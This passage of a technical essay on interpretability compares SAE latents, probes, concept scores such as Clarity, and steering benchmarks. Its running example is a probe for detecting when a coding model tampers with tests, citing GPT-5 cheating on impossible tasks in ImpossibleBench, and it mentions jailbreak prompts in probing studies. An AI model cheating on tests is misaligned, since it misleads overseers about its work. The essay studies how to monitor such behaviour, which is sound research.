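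δ = (1 − the smaller of precision and recall) / (the smaller of P(C = 0) and P(Z = 0))

Precision is the share of texts with the concept on which the latent is active, and recall is the share of texts activating the latent that contain the concept. The denominator is usually close to 1, since most latents are inactive on most texts. Proposition 3.1 in the paper states that if Y lies between 0 and 1, S(C) and S(Z) differ by at most δ. In particular,

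S(C) ≥ S(Z) − δ

The texts that contain the concept overlap with the texts that activate the latent. Texts outside the overlap make up a share 1 − precision of one group and 1 − recall of the other. Since Y is between 0 and 1, its average differs most between the groups when Y is 1 for all the texts outside the overlap in one group and 0 for all those in the other. Even then, the difference can't exceed e, the larger of the two shares.

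The texts without the concept and the texts on which the latent is inactive also overlap, and any difference between them comes from the same mismatched texts. The larger these two groups are, the less effect the mismatched texts have. If q is the smaller of P(C = 0) and P(Z = 0), this second difference is at most e(1 − q)/q. Adding the two bounds gives e + e(1 − q)/q = e/q, which is δ.

Suppose a latent has a separation score of 0.30, its description has a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.80, and the smaller rate of inactivity is 0.95. Then δ = 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, and the concept's separation score must be at least 0.09. If recall falls to 0.60, δ rises to 0.42 and the lower bound drops to −0.12, which is uninformative because a separation score can't be negative. For this latent, the bound is useful only if precision and recall are both above about 0.72.

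This is a worst case, and the typical loss is probably much smaller. If the concept carries no information about Y beyond what the latent carries, we can multiply the links again:

S(C) = S(Z) × [P(Z = 1 | C = 1) − P(Z = 1 | C = 0)]

In the example, this gives 0.30 × (0.85 − 0.01), or 0.25. With a recall of 0.60, the result is still 0.25. At that recall, the concept misses many of the texts that activate the latent, but these make up only about 2% of the texts without the concept, so they barely change that group's average. However, the concept applies to fewer texts, so it can explain less of the overall variation in Y.

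### HypotheSAEs in practice

Movva and colleagues follow the proposition's logic in three steps. They first train SAEs on text embeddings, each a list of 1,536 numbers that an OpenAI model computes to represent a whole text. The SAEs have only 32 to 4,096 latents because each one only has to cover the subject matter of one dataset.

The second step uses the Lasso to predict the target from the latents, adjusting the penalty until exactly the desired number of latents have non-zero weights. In the third step, GPT-4o receives, for each selected latent, ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and proposes a concept that distinguishes them. It does this three times. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, then checks 200 further texts for each proposed concept, and the researchers keep the concept whose presence best matches strong activation, as measured by F1.

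They tested the method on three real datasets. Headlines comes from experiments in which the website Upworthy showed visitors different headlines for the same article, and the task is to predict which of two headlines got the higher click rate. Yelp contains restaurant reviews with ratings from one to five stars, which would have to be rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for the proposition to apply. Congress contains speeches from the US Congress of 2005–07, and the target is the speaker's party.

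For comparison, the researchers ran three other methods. BERTopic groups the embeddings into topics. NLParam trains a small network to predict the target through a narrow layer, then has a language model name the units of that layer. HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples and asks it for hypotheses, then uses the examples the model gets wrong to generate more hypotheses.

Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. GPT-4o-mini marked which held-out texts fitted each hypothesis, and a single regression then predicted the target from all 20. The table shows how many hypotheses had a statistically significant weight after correction for multiple tests. The number in brackets measures how well all 20 together predicted the target, using AUROC for Headlines and Congress and R² (the share of the variation in ratings explained) for Yelp.

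| Method | Headlines | Yelp | Congress | Significant, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.76) | 15 (0.70) | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) | 20 |

On Yelp and Congress, NLParam and HypoGeniC used at most 20,000 training texts, because both call a language model for every training example, which would have made a full run expensive. This limit can't explain the gap on Headlines, where both methods used the whole training set and still found far fewer significant hypotheses.

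The researchers also tested the methods on Wikipedia articles and summaries of Congressional bills. They had built the target from known topics, so they could check whether a method recovered those topics. HypotheSAEs came first on eight of nine measures.

The count of significant hypotheses tends to be higher when the hypotheses are varied, since near-duplicates in the same regression compete for the same weight. It is a weaker guide to how well each hypothesis predicts. The 15 significant concepts for Headlines have individual AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58, so none is a good predictor alone. Researchers also don't always want the most predictive hypotheses. HypoGeniC explained slightly more of the variation in Yelp ratings than HypotheSAEs, but some of its best hypotheses, such as disappointment with the overall experience, nearly restate the rating. HypotheSAEs found more specific ones,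 including food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

This use of SAEs differs from the comparisons in the previous section, where the researcher had already chosen a variable and features built from labels generally represented it better than latents did. *Position* (2025) argues that the advantage of SAEs is in listing concepts nobody has thought of yet. With HypotheSAEs, the researcher supplies labels for Y and gets candidates for M. For a rare behaviour such as tampering, there may be too few labels of Y for the second step to work.

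### Where the predictive power goes

The proposition suggests that a more faithful description should predict the target better. To test this, Movva and colleagues generated ten descriptions for each of the 20 latents that best predicted Yelp ratings, then compared the most and least faithful description of each latent. The median F1 was 0.79 for the most faithful descriptions and 0.53 for the least faithful. As a set, the most faithful descriptions explained 76% of the variation in ratings, compared with 61% for the least faithful. The more faithful description predicted ratings better for 17 of the 20 latents.

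One latent shows how much the wording of a description can matter. The better description, about disputes over bills or refunds, explained 10% of the variation in ratings. The worse one, about management trying to respond to a problem, explained 0.3%, perhaps because some of those reviewers were pleased with the response.

These results support the proposition's general direction, but the bound would rarely guarantee much at this level of fidelity. An F1 of 0.79 means precision or recall is at most 0.79, so δ would be at least 0.21 if the match were equally good across all texts. The researchers measured F1 on equal numbers of strongly and weakly activating texts, so the true δ could be quite different. The significant concepts for Headlines have separation scores between 0.09 and 0.26. If the latents' scores are similar, a δ of 0.21 makes the lower bound positive for only the strongest.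 For Yelp, where the scores run from about 0.28 to 0.63 after rescaling, the lower bound would be positive for all of them. In both cases, the evidence that a concept predicts the target comes from testing it on held-out texts.

The researchers also fitted a predictor at each stage of the method to see where performance dropped. They compared the original embeddings, all the SAE latents, the 20 selected latents and the 20 verbal concepts. The main loss occurred at a different stage in each dataset:

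- On Headlines, the biggest drop came from replacing the embeddings with the SAE's latents, which cost 0.08 in AUROC. A larger SAE didn't help, possibly because the dataset has only about 14,000 headlines.
- On Yelp, the latents kept most of the embeddings' predictive power, but putting the selected latents into words lowered R² by 0.06. The descriptions may be inaccurate, GPT-4o-mini may have applied them badly, or a yes/no answer may lose information that a latent's numerical value contains.
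- On Congress, the only loss came from going from 4,096 latents to 20, and the verbal concepts predicted party as well as the 20 latents did. When the researchers asked for 100 hypotheses instead, 33 were significant.

A researcher with some labels of Y could make the same comparison for a probe by fitting predictors of Y to the full activations, to the probe's score and to M itself. This would show whether the first or the second link loses more.

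### When the inputs change

The identity and the proposition each describe a single distribution of inputs, and their quantities can change a lot when that distribution changes. Even the first link can weaken when the probe responds to each kind of task exactly as before. Suppose a probe's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with impossibility on a test set with equal numbers of impossible and solvable tasks. If only 2% of tasks in real use are impossible, the correlation falls to about 0.35, assuming that the scores vary equally within each group. The AUROC stays the same. A correlation measured on constructed pairs therefore can't be used directly in the identity to predict how the probe will perform in real use.

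The second link can change even more. Suppose that half of a company's tasks were impossible, and that its model never cheated on solvable tasks but cheated on impossible ones as often as GPT-5 did in ImpossibleBench, which was 92% of the time under the loose prompt and 1% under the strict one. The correlation between impossibility and cheating would be 0.92 under the loose prompt and 0.07 under the strict one. With a first link of 0.8 and p = 0, switching from the loose prompt to the strict one would lower the probe's correlation with cheating from 0.74 to 0.06.

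A link can also change sign. In the HypotheSAEs results for Congress, the procedural phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was the concept that most strongly marked Republican speakers. Republicans held the majority in both chambers at the time, and the majority party manages the schedule, so the phrase may well have marked Democrats after they took control in 2007.

Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, tested this problem by building two collections of bill summaries. Certain topics were characteristic of the first collection before 2011 and of the second afterwards, so the differences cancelled out over the whole period. The selection method from HypotheSAEs recovered the true differences with an average F1 of 0.36. Adding regression terms that let each latent's weight depend on the period raised this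 to 0.58. A language model given examples of the true differences reached 0.79.

The remedy works only if the researcher knows which variable to include. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't discover the relevant variables or correct for missing ones, and they cite earlier work suggesting that such reversals are rare in practice. Changes in the strength of a link are probably a more common problem. The strictness of the prompt is an obvious variable to include for the tampering probe, but there may be others that nobody has thought of.

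We can't infer from either result what would happen if someone deliberately changed F, M or the concept. In the Headlines data, the website assigned headlines to visitors at random, so a difference in clicks between two versions is an effect of the headline as a whole. But the versions usually differ in several ways. Although headlines that mention surprise got more clicks on average, adding a mention of surprise to an existing headline might not increase its clicks.

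## How can predictive power and interpretability be combined in one score?

Among several features or models, often one predicts Y best, another has a more accurate description and another uses fewer concepts. To pick one automatically or rank them all in a benchmark, a researcher needs a rule that turns these measurements into a single order. Any such rule implicitly sets how much predictive power is worth giving up for interpretability.

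### What goes into the score

Predictive power is usually accuracy or AUROC on Y. Interpretability is harder to measure, and researchers use several quantities for it. One is agreement with M (the first link), and another is the fidelity of a feature's verbal description. A third is the number of active features, because people can check a list of ten concepts but not two hundred. Researchers can also ask people, for example, whether an explanation makes them trust the model's answer.

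A high score on one of these quantities doesn't guarantee a high score on the others. In the coding example, an SAE latent might have the faithful description "mentions of contradictory requirements" and still be a poor measure of whether the model represents the task as impossible. Similarly, a list of three concepts is easy to read even if all three are wrong.

The components also need comparable scales. A feature with an AUROC of 0.5 predicts no better than guessing, but if its fidelity is 0.8, even the harmonic mean (explained below) of the two is 0.62. Rescaling AUROC to 2 × AUROC − 1 gives guessing a score of zero. The lower bound S − δ from the previous section also trades predictive power against fidelity. Its one-to-one rate follows from a proof, but most combined scores have no such derivation.

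### Clarity

Panousis and Marcos designed a score called Clarity for concept bottleneck models. A concept counts as active on an image when its value reaches a threshold, and the score has three components:

- Sparsity is the share of concepts that are inactive, averaged over images.
- Precision is the share of active concepts that human annotators marked as present in that image, again averaged. An image with no active concepts counts as zero.
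- Accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly using only the active concepts.

Clarity is their harmonic mean:

Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy)

As with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a component near zero has a very large reciprocal, which pulls the whole score towards zero.

The main test uses about 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species, annotated with 312 attributes such as "black wings". Two of the models show how the score works. Both use the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. The CLIP model's concept scores are the similarities CLIP computes between the photograph and the name of each attribute. The label-trained model gets its concept scores from a linear layer trained on the annotations.

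The CLIP model has an accuracy of 83.2%, a sparsity of 0.837 and a precision of 0.153:

3 / (1.202 + 1.195 + 6.536) = 0.336

(The published figure is 0.33.) The label-trained model has an accuracy of 77.5%, a sparsity of 0.966 and a precision of 0.538:

3 / (1.290 + 1.035 + 1.859) = 0.717, or 0.72

The CLIP model activates about 51 attributes per photograph, of which about 15% are correct, while the label-trained model activates about 11, of which about 54% are correct. If attributes were picked at random, roughly 10% would be correct. CLIP's raw concept scores also had an AUROC of only 0.565 for the annotated attributes. Much of the CLIP model's accuracy probably comes from other information about the species in those scores, which is a form of leakage.

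Clarity doesn't penalise a model for leaving out attributes that are present. In one photograph of a cactus wren, annotators marked 34 attributes, and a label-trained model selected 12, of which 6 were correct. Panousis and Marcos deliberately chose precision so that descriptions could be informative but incomplete. That seems reasonable for explaining a bird classification, but it would be a bad choice for a monitor meant to detect when a coding model represents its task as impossible, where missed cases matter most.

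### How the rules differ

The table applies five rules to the two bird models. The last column shows how many points of accuracy the CLIP model would have to gain to make up for losing one point of precision.

| Rule | CLIP model | Label-trained model | Accuracy needed per point of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 0.61 | 0.76 | 1 point |
| Product | 0.11 | 0.40 | about 5 points |
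| Harmonic mean (Clarity) | 0.34 | 0.72 | about 30 points |
| Precision of at least 0.5, then highest accuracy | rejected | 0.775 | no amount is enough |
| Pareto front | kept | kept | no rate |

With an arithmetic mean, the rate is constant and depends only on the weights. A product changes by the percentage change in each component, so the rate is accuracy divided by precision, or 0.832/0.153 ≈ 5.4. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product, ranks models identically. With a harmonic mean, the rate is the square of that ratio, or about 30, because a small change in a component x changes 1/x in proportion to 1/x². The CLIP model has only 17 points of accuracy left to gain, so it couldn't make up for the loss of even one point of precision. Perfect accuracy and sparsity would raise its Clarity only from 0.34 to 0.35.

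Clarity is approximately "non-compensatory", as Panousis and Marcos call it, only when one component is far below the others. At the label-trained model's scores, a two-point gain in accuracy makes up for a one-point loss in precision.

The arithmetic mean also puts the label-trained model ahead, unless accuracy gets nearly all the weight. Let w be the weight on accuracy and split the rest equally between sparsity and precision. The CLIP model leads by 0.057 on accuracy and trails by 0.129 on sparsity and 0.385 on precision. It therefore comes out ahead only if

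0.057w > (1 − w)(0.129 + 0.385)/2

which means w > 0.82. The choice between averages matters more in closer cases. Using a smaller version of CLIP, Panousis and Marcos trained one model with an accuracy of 58.7%, a sparsity of 0.980 and a precision of 0.181, and another with 76.6%, 0.838 and 0.148. Their arithmetic means are practically equal, at 0.583 and 0.584, but their Clarity scores are 0.36 and 0.32.

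Setting a minimum threshold and then ranking what passes is easy to explain and suits cases where a feature is useless below some level. However, the result can depend heavily on the choice of threshold. Panousis and Marcos trained six bird models with ViT-L/14, combining two sources of concept scores with three ways of making the concepts sparse. If we require a precision of 0.5, only the label-trained model above qualifies. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 changes the winner to a model with 80.0% accuracy and a precision of 0.339, because precision beyond the threshold does not affect the ranking.

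An option is on the Pareto front if no other option is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. Four of the six models are on the front, so someone still has to choose among them.

### Does Clarity match human judgement?

Panousis and Marcos recruited 50 people online and showed each of them 30 bird photographs, along with a model's active concepts and how much each concept contributed to the classification. Participants rated whether the model had classified the bird correctly, from −2 (almost sure it was wrong) to 2 (almost sure it was right). The researchers defined trust in a model as its average rating. Trust had a correlation of 0.97 with both Clarity and the geometric mean, 0.94 with precision alone and 0.91 with the arithmetic mean.

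Each of those correlations has only eight data points, one per model, since the study used 800 image-model pairs made from 100 images. The models also form two groups. The label-trained ones have an average trust of 0.79 and an average Clarity of 0.56, while those that use CLIP's similarities have averages of −0.03 and 0.25. Any measure that separates the two groups will correlate strongly with trust. With eight independent points, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.86 to above 0.99 for Clarity and from 0.58 to 0.98 for the arithmetic mean. The study is good evidence that people trust the explanations of the label-trained models more, but it provides little evidence about which average is best.

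The results also give no reason to include sparsity in the score. When the researchers predicted trust from Clarity and sparsity together, sparsity did not detectably improve the prediction, and a version of Clarity without sparsity had the same correlation with trust.

Trust is also a doubtful measure of understanding. Its correlation with the models' actual accuracy was −0.47, which isn't statistically significant with eight models but doesn't suggest that people trusted the more accurate ones. Panousis and Marcos conclude that explanations with low Clarity leave users unable to judge whether the model is right. Testing that would require knowing how often each participant's judgement was correct, but an average trust rating measures only how confident people were in the model. An explanation full of plausible attributes could raise confidence equally for right and wrong classifications.

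Another limitation, which Panousis and Marcos acknowledge, is that precision requires someone to label every concept on every example. In the tampering case, the constructed tasks supply labels for only one concept, not hundreds.

Annotators also miss attributes that are present. If they marked only 80% of them, and their omissions were unrelated to which attributes a model selected, the CLIP model's true precision would be about 0.19 instead of 0.153. Its arithmetic mean would rise by only 0.01, but its Clarity would rise from 0.34 to 0.39. Panousis and Marcos suggest that a harmonic mean would still penalise bad concepts when precision is only a noisy estimate. That is probably right, but because a harmonic mean is most sensitive to its lowest component, it also magnifies errors in that component, which in their results is usually precision.

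### One number or several?

Panousis and Marcos argue against using a Pareto front to judge concept bottlenecks. They think multi-objective methods generally let strength in one component offset weakness in another, so a model with excellent accuracy and no correct concepts could look good. Such a model can be on the front. The CLIP model is on it because it has the highest accuracy of the six models.

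But being on the front only means that no other model beats it on every metric, and anyone who looks at its components will see the precision of 0.153. The hidden failures that Panousis and Marcos describe occur when researchers compare only accuracy and sparsity. Including precision in the front addresses this problem. They also object that separate metrics can hide breakdowns on particular images, but Clarity has the same weakness because it averages each component over all images before combining them.

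Pareto fronts often exclude very few options. For an ordinary concept bottleneck model, Panousis and Marcos report results at ten activation thresholds. Eight of the results are on the front, ranging from 81% accuracy with a precision of 0.13 to 15% accuracy with a precision of 0.88. A researcher who has to set the threshold automatically needs another rule, and Clarity is a sensible one.

For reporting results, the components are more informative than the combined score. In their comparison of architectures, Panousis and Marcos give this ordinary model a Clarity of 0.63 and their own best model 0.72, but the 0.63 matches the harmonic mean of accuracy and precision alone. The scores are 0.711 and 0.717 if sparsity is included for both models, and 0.634 and 0.635 if it is left out of both. These differences are smaller than the standard deviation in Clarity of about 0.008 that they found when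 they retrained a related model five times, so the two models are effectively tied. However, the ordinary model has an accuracy of 61.7% and a precision of 0.653, while the other has 77.5% and 0.538. Which is better depends on whether the user mainly needs the right species or a correct description of the bird.

### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) use a similar score to evaluate ways of controlling language models. For each of four layers, two in Gemma-2 2B and two in Gemma-2 9B, they took 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE latents. Each method had to detect a concept in text, steer the model to express it in its answers, or both.

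For steering, another language model gives each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it expresses the concept, how well it relates to the user's instruction and how fluent it is. The answer's score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, or zero if any rating is zero. For example, ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. Wu and colleagues then average the scores over answers and concepts. They choose the steering strength using half of the instructions and measure the score on the other half.

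Unlike Clarity, the AxBench score combines the components for each answer before averaging across answers, which can make a large difference. Suppose half the answers express the concept and ignore the instruction (2, 0, 2), and the other half do the reverse (0, 2, 2). Every answer has a harmonic mean of 0, so the AxBench score is 0. Averaging each component first would give 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2.

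The table shows the average results for the main methods. LoRA fine-tunes a network by training small additions to its weights. ReFT-r1, from the same paper, trains one direction for both detection and steering.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
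| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting, which means instructing the model to include the concept, steered best. Choosing SAE latents by how well they detected the concept in labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. A score that averaged detection and steering would have hidden this difference. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor SAE results at least partly to the published descriptions of the latents, which often concern individual words and miss more abstract patterns.

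### What later work changed

The result for prompting has held up. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports a score of 1.079 for its own prompts on Gemma-2 9B, close to the original 1.075. But trained steering methods have improved. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained interventions to make answers with the concept more likely than answers without it. This substantially narrowed the gap to prompting in models of 2 to 27 billion parameters.

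*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) uses a latent only if its output score meets a minimum threshold. This score measures how much amplifying the latent on a neutral prompt raises the probability of the words associated with it. With a strict threshold, SAE steering in Gemma-2 9B scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench.

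Only part of that gain comes from the threshold, because their own runs without it already scored 0.293 and 0.387. The threshold may also make the test easier. Each AxBench concept comes from one latent, so discarding latents presumably removes the concepts that are hardest to steer towards.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) combined thresholds with ranking in *Steering LLMs?*. They used tags on Stack Exchange posts as concept labels, and dropped tags with too few posts and latents with low output scores. They then ranked the latent-tag pairs by a version of F1 that adjusts for how common each tag is, and kept the top 50. On several forums, the selected latents steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but not as well as prompting. Prompting also scored higher with these tags than with the original descriptions, so the concepts were probably easier. The output-score threshold made only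 a modest difference.

Jørgensen and Hansen also found answers that clearly matched the concept but received a concept rating of 0. One such mistake makes the harmonic mean 0, however good the other ratings are. If the answer should have received 2 on all three ratings, the arithmetic mean would still be 1.33.

A combined score also doesn't reflect side effects it leaves out. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on Gemma-2 2B and 9B using 15 metrics, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to prompts meant to bypass safety training. Some newer methods beat prompting on AxBench's overall score, including A-PSR, which learns a steering direction and adjusts its strength for each token. But no activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing worse on the average of eleven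 side effects.

This doesn't make prompting better for every purpose. On 50 concepts in the 2B model, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.31 points and lowered the rating for relevance to the instruction by 0.48, while prompting raised the first by 0.96 and lowered the second by 0.11. Someone who needs the concept to be prominent might accept A-PSR's larger loss of relevance. The average of side effects gives equal weight to all eleven, so a serious loss of safety could go unnoticed among ten small changes. The ranking of methods varied across side effects, so Yang and colleagues also plot the side effects by category.

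## How much predictive power does interpretability cost?

We need experiments to find out how much predictive power we lose by choosing interpretable predictors. We can predict the same variable with a dense probe that uses the full activation, a sparse probe that uses a few SAE latents, and a concept-only model that uses only the values of named concepts. The sparse probe and the concept-only model use less information, but they could still do better on new data, because a predictor with fewer input variables can fit fewer accidental patterns in its training data.

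HypotheSAEs came close to this by comparing text embeddings, latents and verbal concepts, and found some loss of predictive power on every real dataset. For a language model's own activations, the best evidence comes from comparing dense probes with sparse ones.

### Dense and sparse probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compares sparse probes with dense baselines on 113 yes/no classification tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline ran on the front page. The probes predict each label from Gemma-2 9B's activation on the last token of the text. Each sparse probe is an L1-regularised regression on the 16 or 128 SAE latents whose average activation differs most between the two classes. The dense baselines are logistic regression and four other standard methods, including a small neural network.

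To avoid counting wins due to chance, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method that did best on validation data for each task, then compared the test results with and without sparse probes among the options. They chose a sparse probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including sparse probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

Sparse probes brought no average improvement in any of the tests with poor data, where the researchers had expected latents to help most. The researchers tried training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the training labels at random.

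They also changed the test inputs on eight tasks, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression usually generalized better than the sparse probe. One latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not activate on the French phrase. Its description was accurate for the English data but did not indicate that the latent would miss the phrase in French.

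In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied one safety task, detecting whether a user's request has harmful intent. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, wordings designed to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts paired harmful-looking text with a harmless question, such as how many words it had. The team trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, which included new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmless prompts look harmful.

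The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the original data and 0.999 on the shifted data. No single latent came close to fitting the training set. Sparse probes with about 20 latents were nearly perfect on the original data but clearly worse than the dense probe on the shifted data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Some of this loss comes from information the SAE discards, not from using so few latents. When the team fitted a dense probe to the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, the AUROC fell by 0.002 on ordinary test data and by 0.048 on the shifted data.

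The comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs, because the team had used them to clean the data. A latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. Without that discovery, the dense probe might have learned to rely on question marks too.

### Do these results count against SAEs?

After these and other negative results, the DeepMind team decided to give SAE research a lower priority. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the probing experiments don't test how well an SAE decomposes activations, because even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that generalise better than dense ones. In his view, the experiments tested a general claim about classification, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. A member of the team replied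 that a small gap would have been acceptable, but such a large gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts.

Both points seem right to me. The results are good evidence about which probe to use, but weaker evidence about what an SAE has learned.

The measured gap also depends on how much effort goes into improving each type of probe. When Kantamneni and colleagues let sparse probes use each latent's highest value across all tokens, the probes beat the baselines on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. That share fell to 8.7% once the dense probes could also combine information from several tokens.

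*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that sparse probes remain accurate when core parts of the SAE are random and never trained. It attributes this to the large number of latents, some of which match a concept by chance. A sparse probe that is as accurate as a dense one is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has learned the concept.

Dense probes can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts, according to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026). In its toy setting, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The training data pair concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3, and the test data pair 1 with 3. Linear probes and SAEs both failed on such new pairings, even with labels for the concepts. Sparse coding, which runs a separate search for the few active concepts behind each input, recovered all the concepts. The dense probe's near-perfect result on harmful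 intent may therefore not hold when concepts appear in new combinations.

### Known and unknown concepts

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues, who also worked on HypotheSAEs, offer a way to reconcile the positive and negative results. They argue that SAEs are better for discovering which concepts matter than for detecting or steering a concept researchers already have in mind. They attribute the weakness in detection to information lost in the SAE's reconstruction. An unreliable latent does less harm in discovery, because once researchers have used it to find a candidate concept, they can label the data for that concept directly and stop using the latent.

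This fits the probing studies well. All their tasks started from a known concept, and both teams found latents useful for spotting unexpected flaws in their data. But a simpler method sometimes found the same flaws. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, a latent that responded to punctuation led Kantamneni and colleagues to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. They then ran an ordinary dense probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and its highest scores were also on punctuation. An SAE probably has a bigger advantage when a dataset has several flaws, because it can separate them into different latents, while a dense probe mixes them into one direction.

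Marks describes a case that the distinction doesn't cover. Suppose a classifier predicts people's professions from their biographies and relies partly on gender. A researcher who wants to remove that influence knows the concept but may have no data that separate gender from profession. With an SAE, the researcher can find the gender-related latents by their descriptions and remove them. (Marks notes that simply deleting gendered words also works well on this task.)

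It may therefore be better to choose between a dense probe and SAE latents by whether good labels exist than by whether the concept is known. In the tampering example, the researchers can construct labelled pairs of possible and impossible tasks, so a dense probe is the obvious choice. If they had recordings of tampering but no idea what led up to it, it would be sensible to look at SAE latents.

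They might not find the right concept among an SAE's features, though, because the SAE may not have learned it. On synthetic data with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, despite explaining about 71% of the variance. Recovery may be better or worse on real activations.

### Training concepts to predict

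An SAE learns latents that help rebuild the activation, whether or not they help predict anything else. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, train concepts for prediction from the start. Their system has an encoder, which turns activations into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder, which has to make predictions from that list. They applied it to Llama-3.1 8B in five steps:

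1. Take a passage of web text, split it into three pieces of 16 tokens each, and run Llama on the first two.
2. For each token in the middle piece, compute the values of 32,768 concept directions from the activation at one layer. Keep the 16 largest values and set the rest to zero.
3. Convert these values back into vectors and give them to the decoder, a copy of Llama with small trainable additions.
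4. Have the decoder predict the third piece one token at a time, and train the encoder and decoder together to make the correct tokens more likely.
5. Freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about Llama, such as what it assumes about the user's marital status.

In symbols, step 4 minimises

−Σ log P(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, concepts)

where sₜ is the t-th token of the third piece. The encoder never receives the questions in step 5, so its concepts have to be useful for many different ones. The target in step 4 is the real continuation of the web text, not what Llama would have written. Huang and colleagues also tried training the decoder to match Llama's own predictions, but the interpretability measures stopped improving sooner.

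Interpretability was measured in two ways. First, a language model described each of 400 randomly sampled concepts, and a second model used each description to predict when the concept would be active. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The second measure was how well the best single concept could identify each of a range of user attributes. Both measures improved as training data increased from 18 to 72 million tokens and began to level off after about 100 million. The improvement depended on an extra training term that revives unused concepts. Without it, nearly a third of the concepts had stopped activating by the end of the 72-million-token run.

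With fewer than 36 million tokens, these concepts were more interpretable than SAE latents trained on the same data. With more data, latents from SAEs that allowed 50 active latents per token became more interpretable than the concepts.

The researchers compared the system's accuracy with that of LatentQA, a similar decoder that receives the full activations. On questions about gender and age, which they had held out of the question training, the concept-based decoder did poorly after little pretraining but roughly matched LatentQA from 36 million tokens onwards. A decoder that used a frozen SAE in place of the trained encoder performed poorly. On this task, using only 16 concepts per token sacrificed almost no accuracy, provided that the researchers trained the concepts for prediction and had enough data.

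The loss in predictive power varied more on harder tasks. In one test, researchers gave Llama dangerous requests hidden in jailbreaks, asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about, and counted how often its answers mentioned the harmful action. When the request was hidden in a story about a dream, the decoder with 16 concepts mentioned the action 50% of the time, compared with less than 30% for every other method. When the request was scattered through a word game, removing the restriction to 16 concepts more than tripled the rate. Performance with 16 concepts generally improved with more pretraining data.

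The concepts behind a correct answer can be hard to interpret. In one example, the system message implied that the user was male, and the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis". In another test, the decoder attributed about half of Llama's refusals to concern about legal liability. Huang and colleagues support this with a concept that was among the most active in 48 of 50 refusals. But its description covers full stops and references to future events as well as legal contexts, so it might be just as active on harmless requests. When the researchers added a known concept to Llama's activations, the SAE's latents included more directly relevant descriptions than the trained concepts did. Training concepts for prediction may therefore make them somewhat harder to interpret.

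### What a missing concept costs

Parisini and colleagues calculate the ceiling that a missing concept puts on accuracy in a simple case. The outcome occurs when a hidden score is above zero, and the score is a weighted sum of normally distributed concepts plus noise. Let S be the variance in the score that the known concepts can predict, and N the variance that remains. Then

best possible accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) arctan √(S/N)

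Suppose that tampering depends equally on how impossible a task looks and how permissive the prompt is, with no noise. If the two are unrelated, S = N, and someone who knows only how impossible the task looks can predict tampering correctly at most 75% of the time. Someone who knows both can reach 100%. The accuracy ceiling rises steeply as the known concepts come close to explaining all the variance in the score. They must explain about 90% of it to allow 90% accuracy, and about 98% to allow 95%.

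A missing concept lowers the ceiling more when it offsets the effect of a known one. Suppose the company gives stricter prompts for tasks that look impossible, so that permissiveness falls by half a unit for each unit of impossibility, with the same unpredictable variation as before. This cancels half the effect of impossibility, and the ceiling drops to about 65%. If permissiveness rises by half a unit instead, the ceiling is about 81%.

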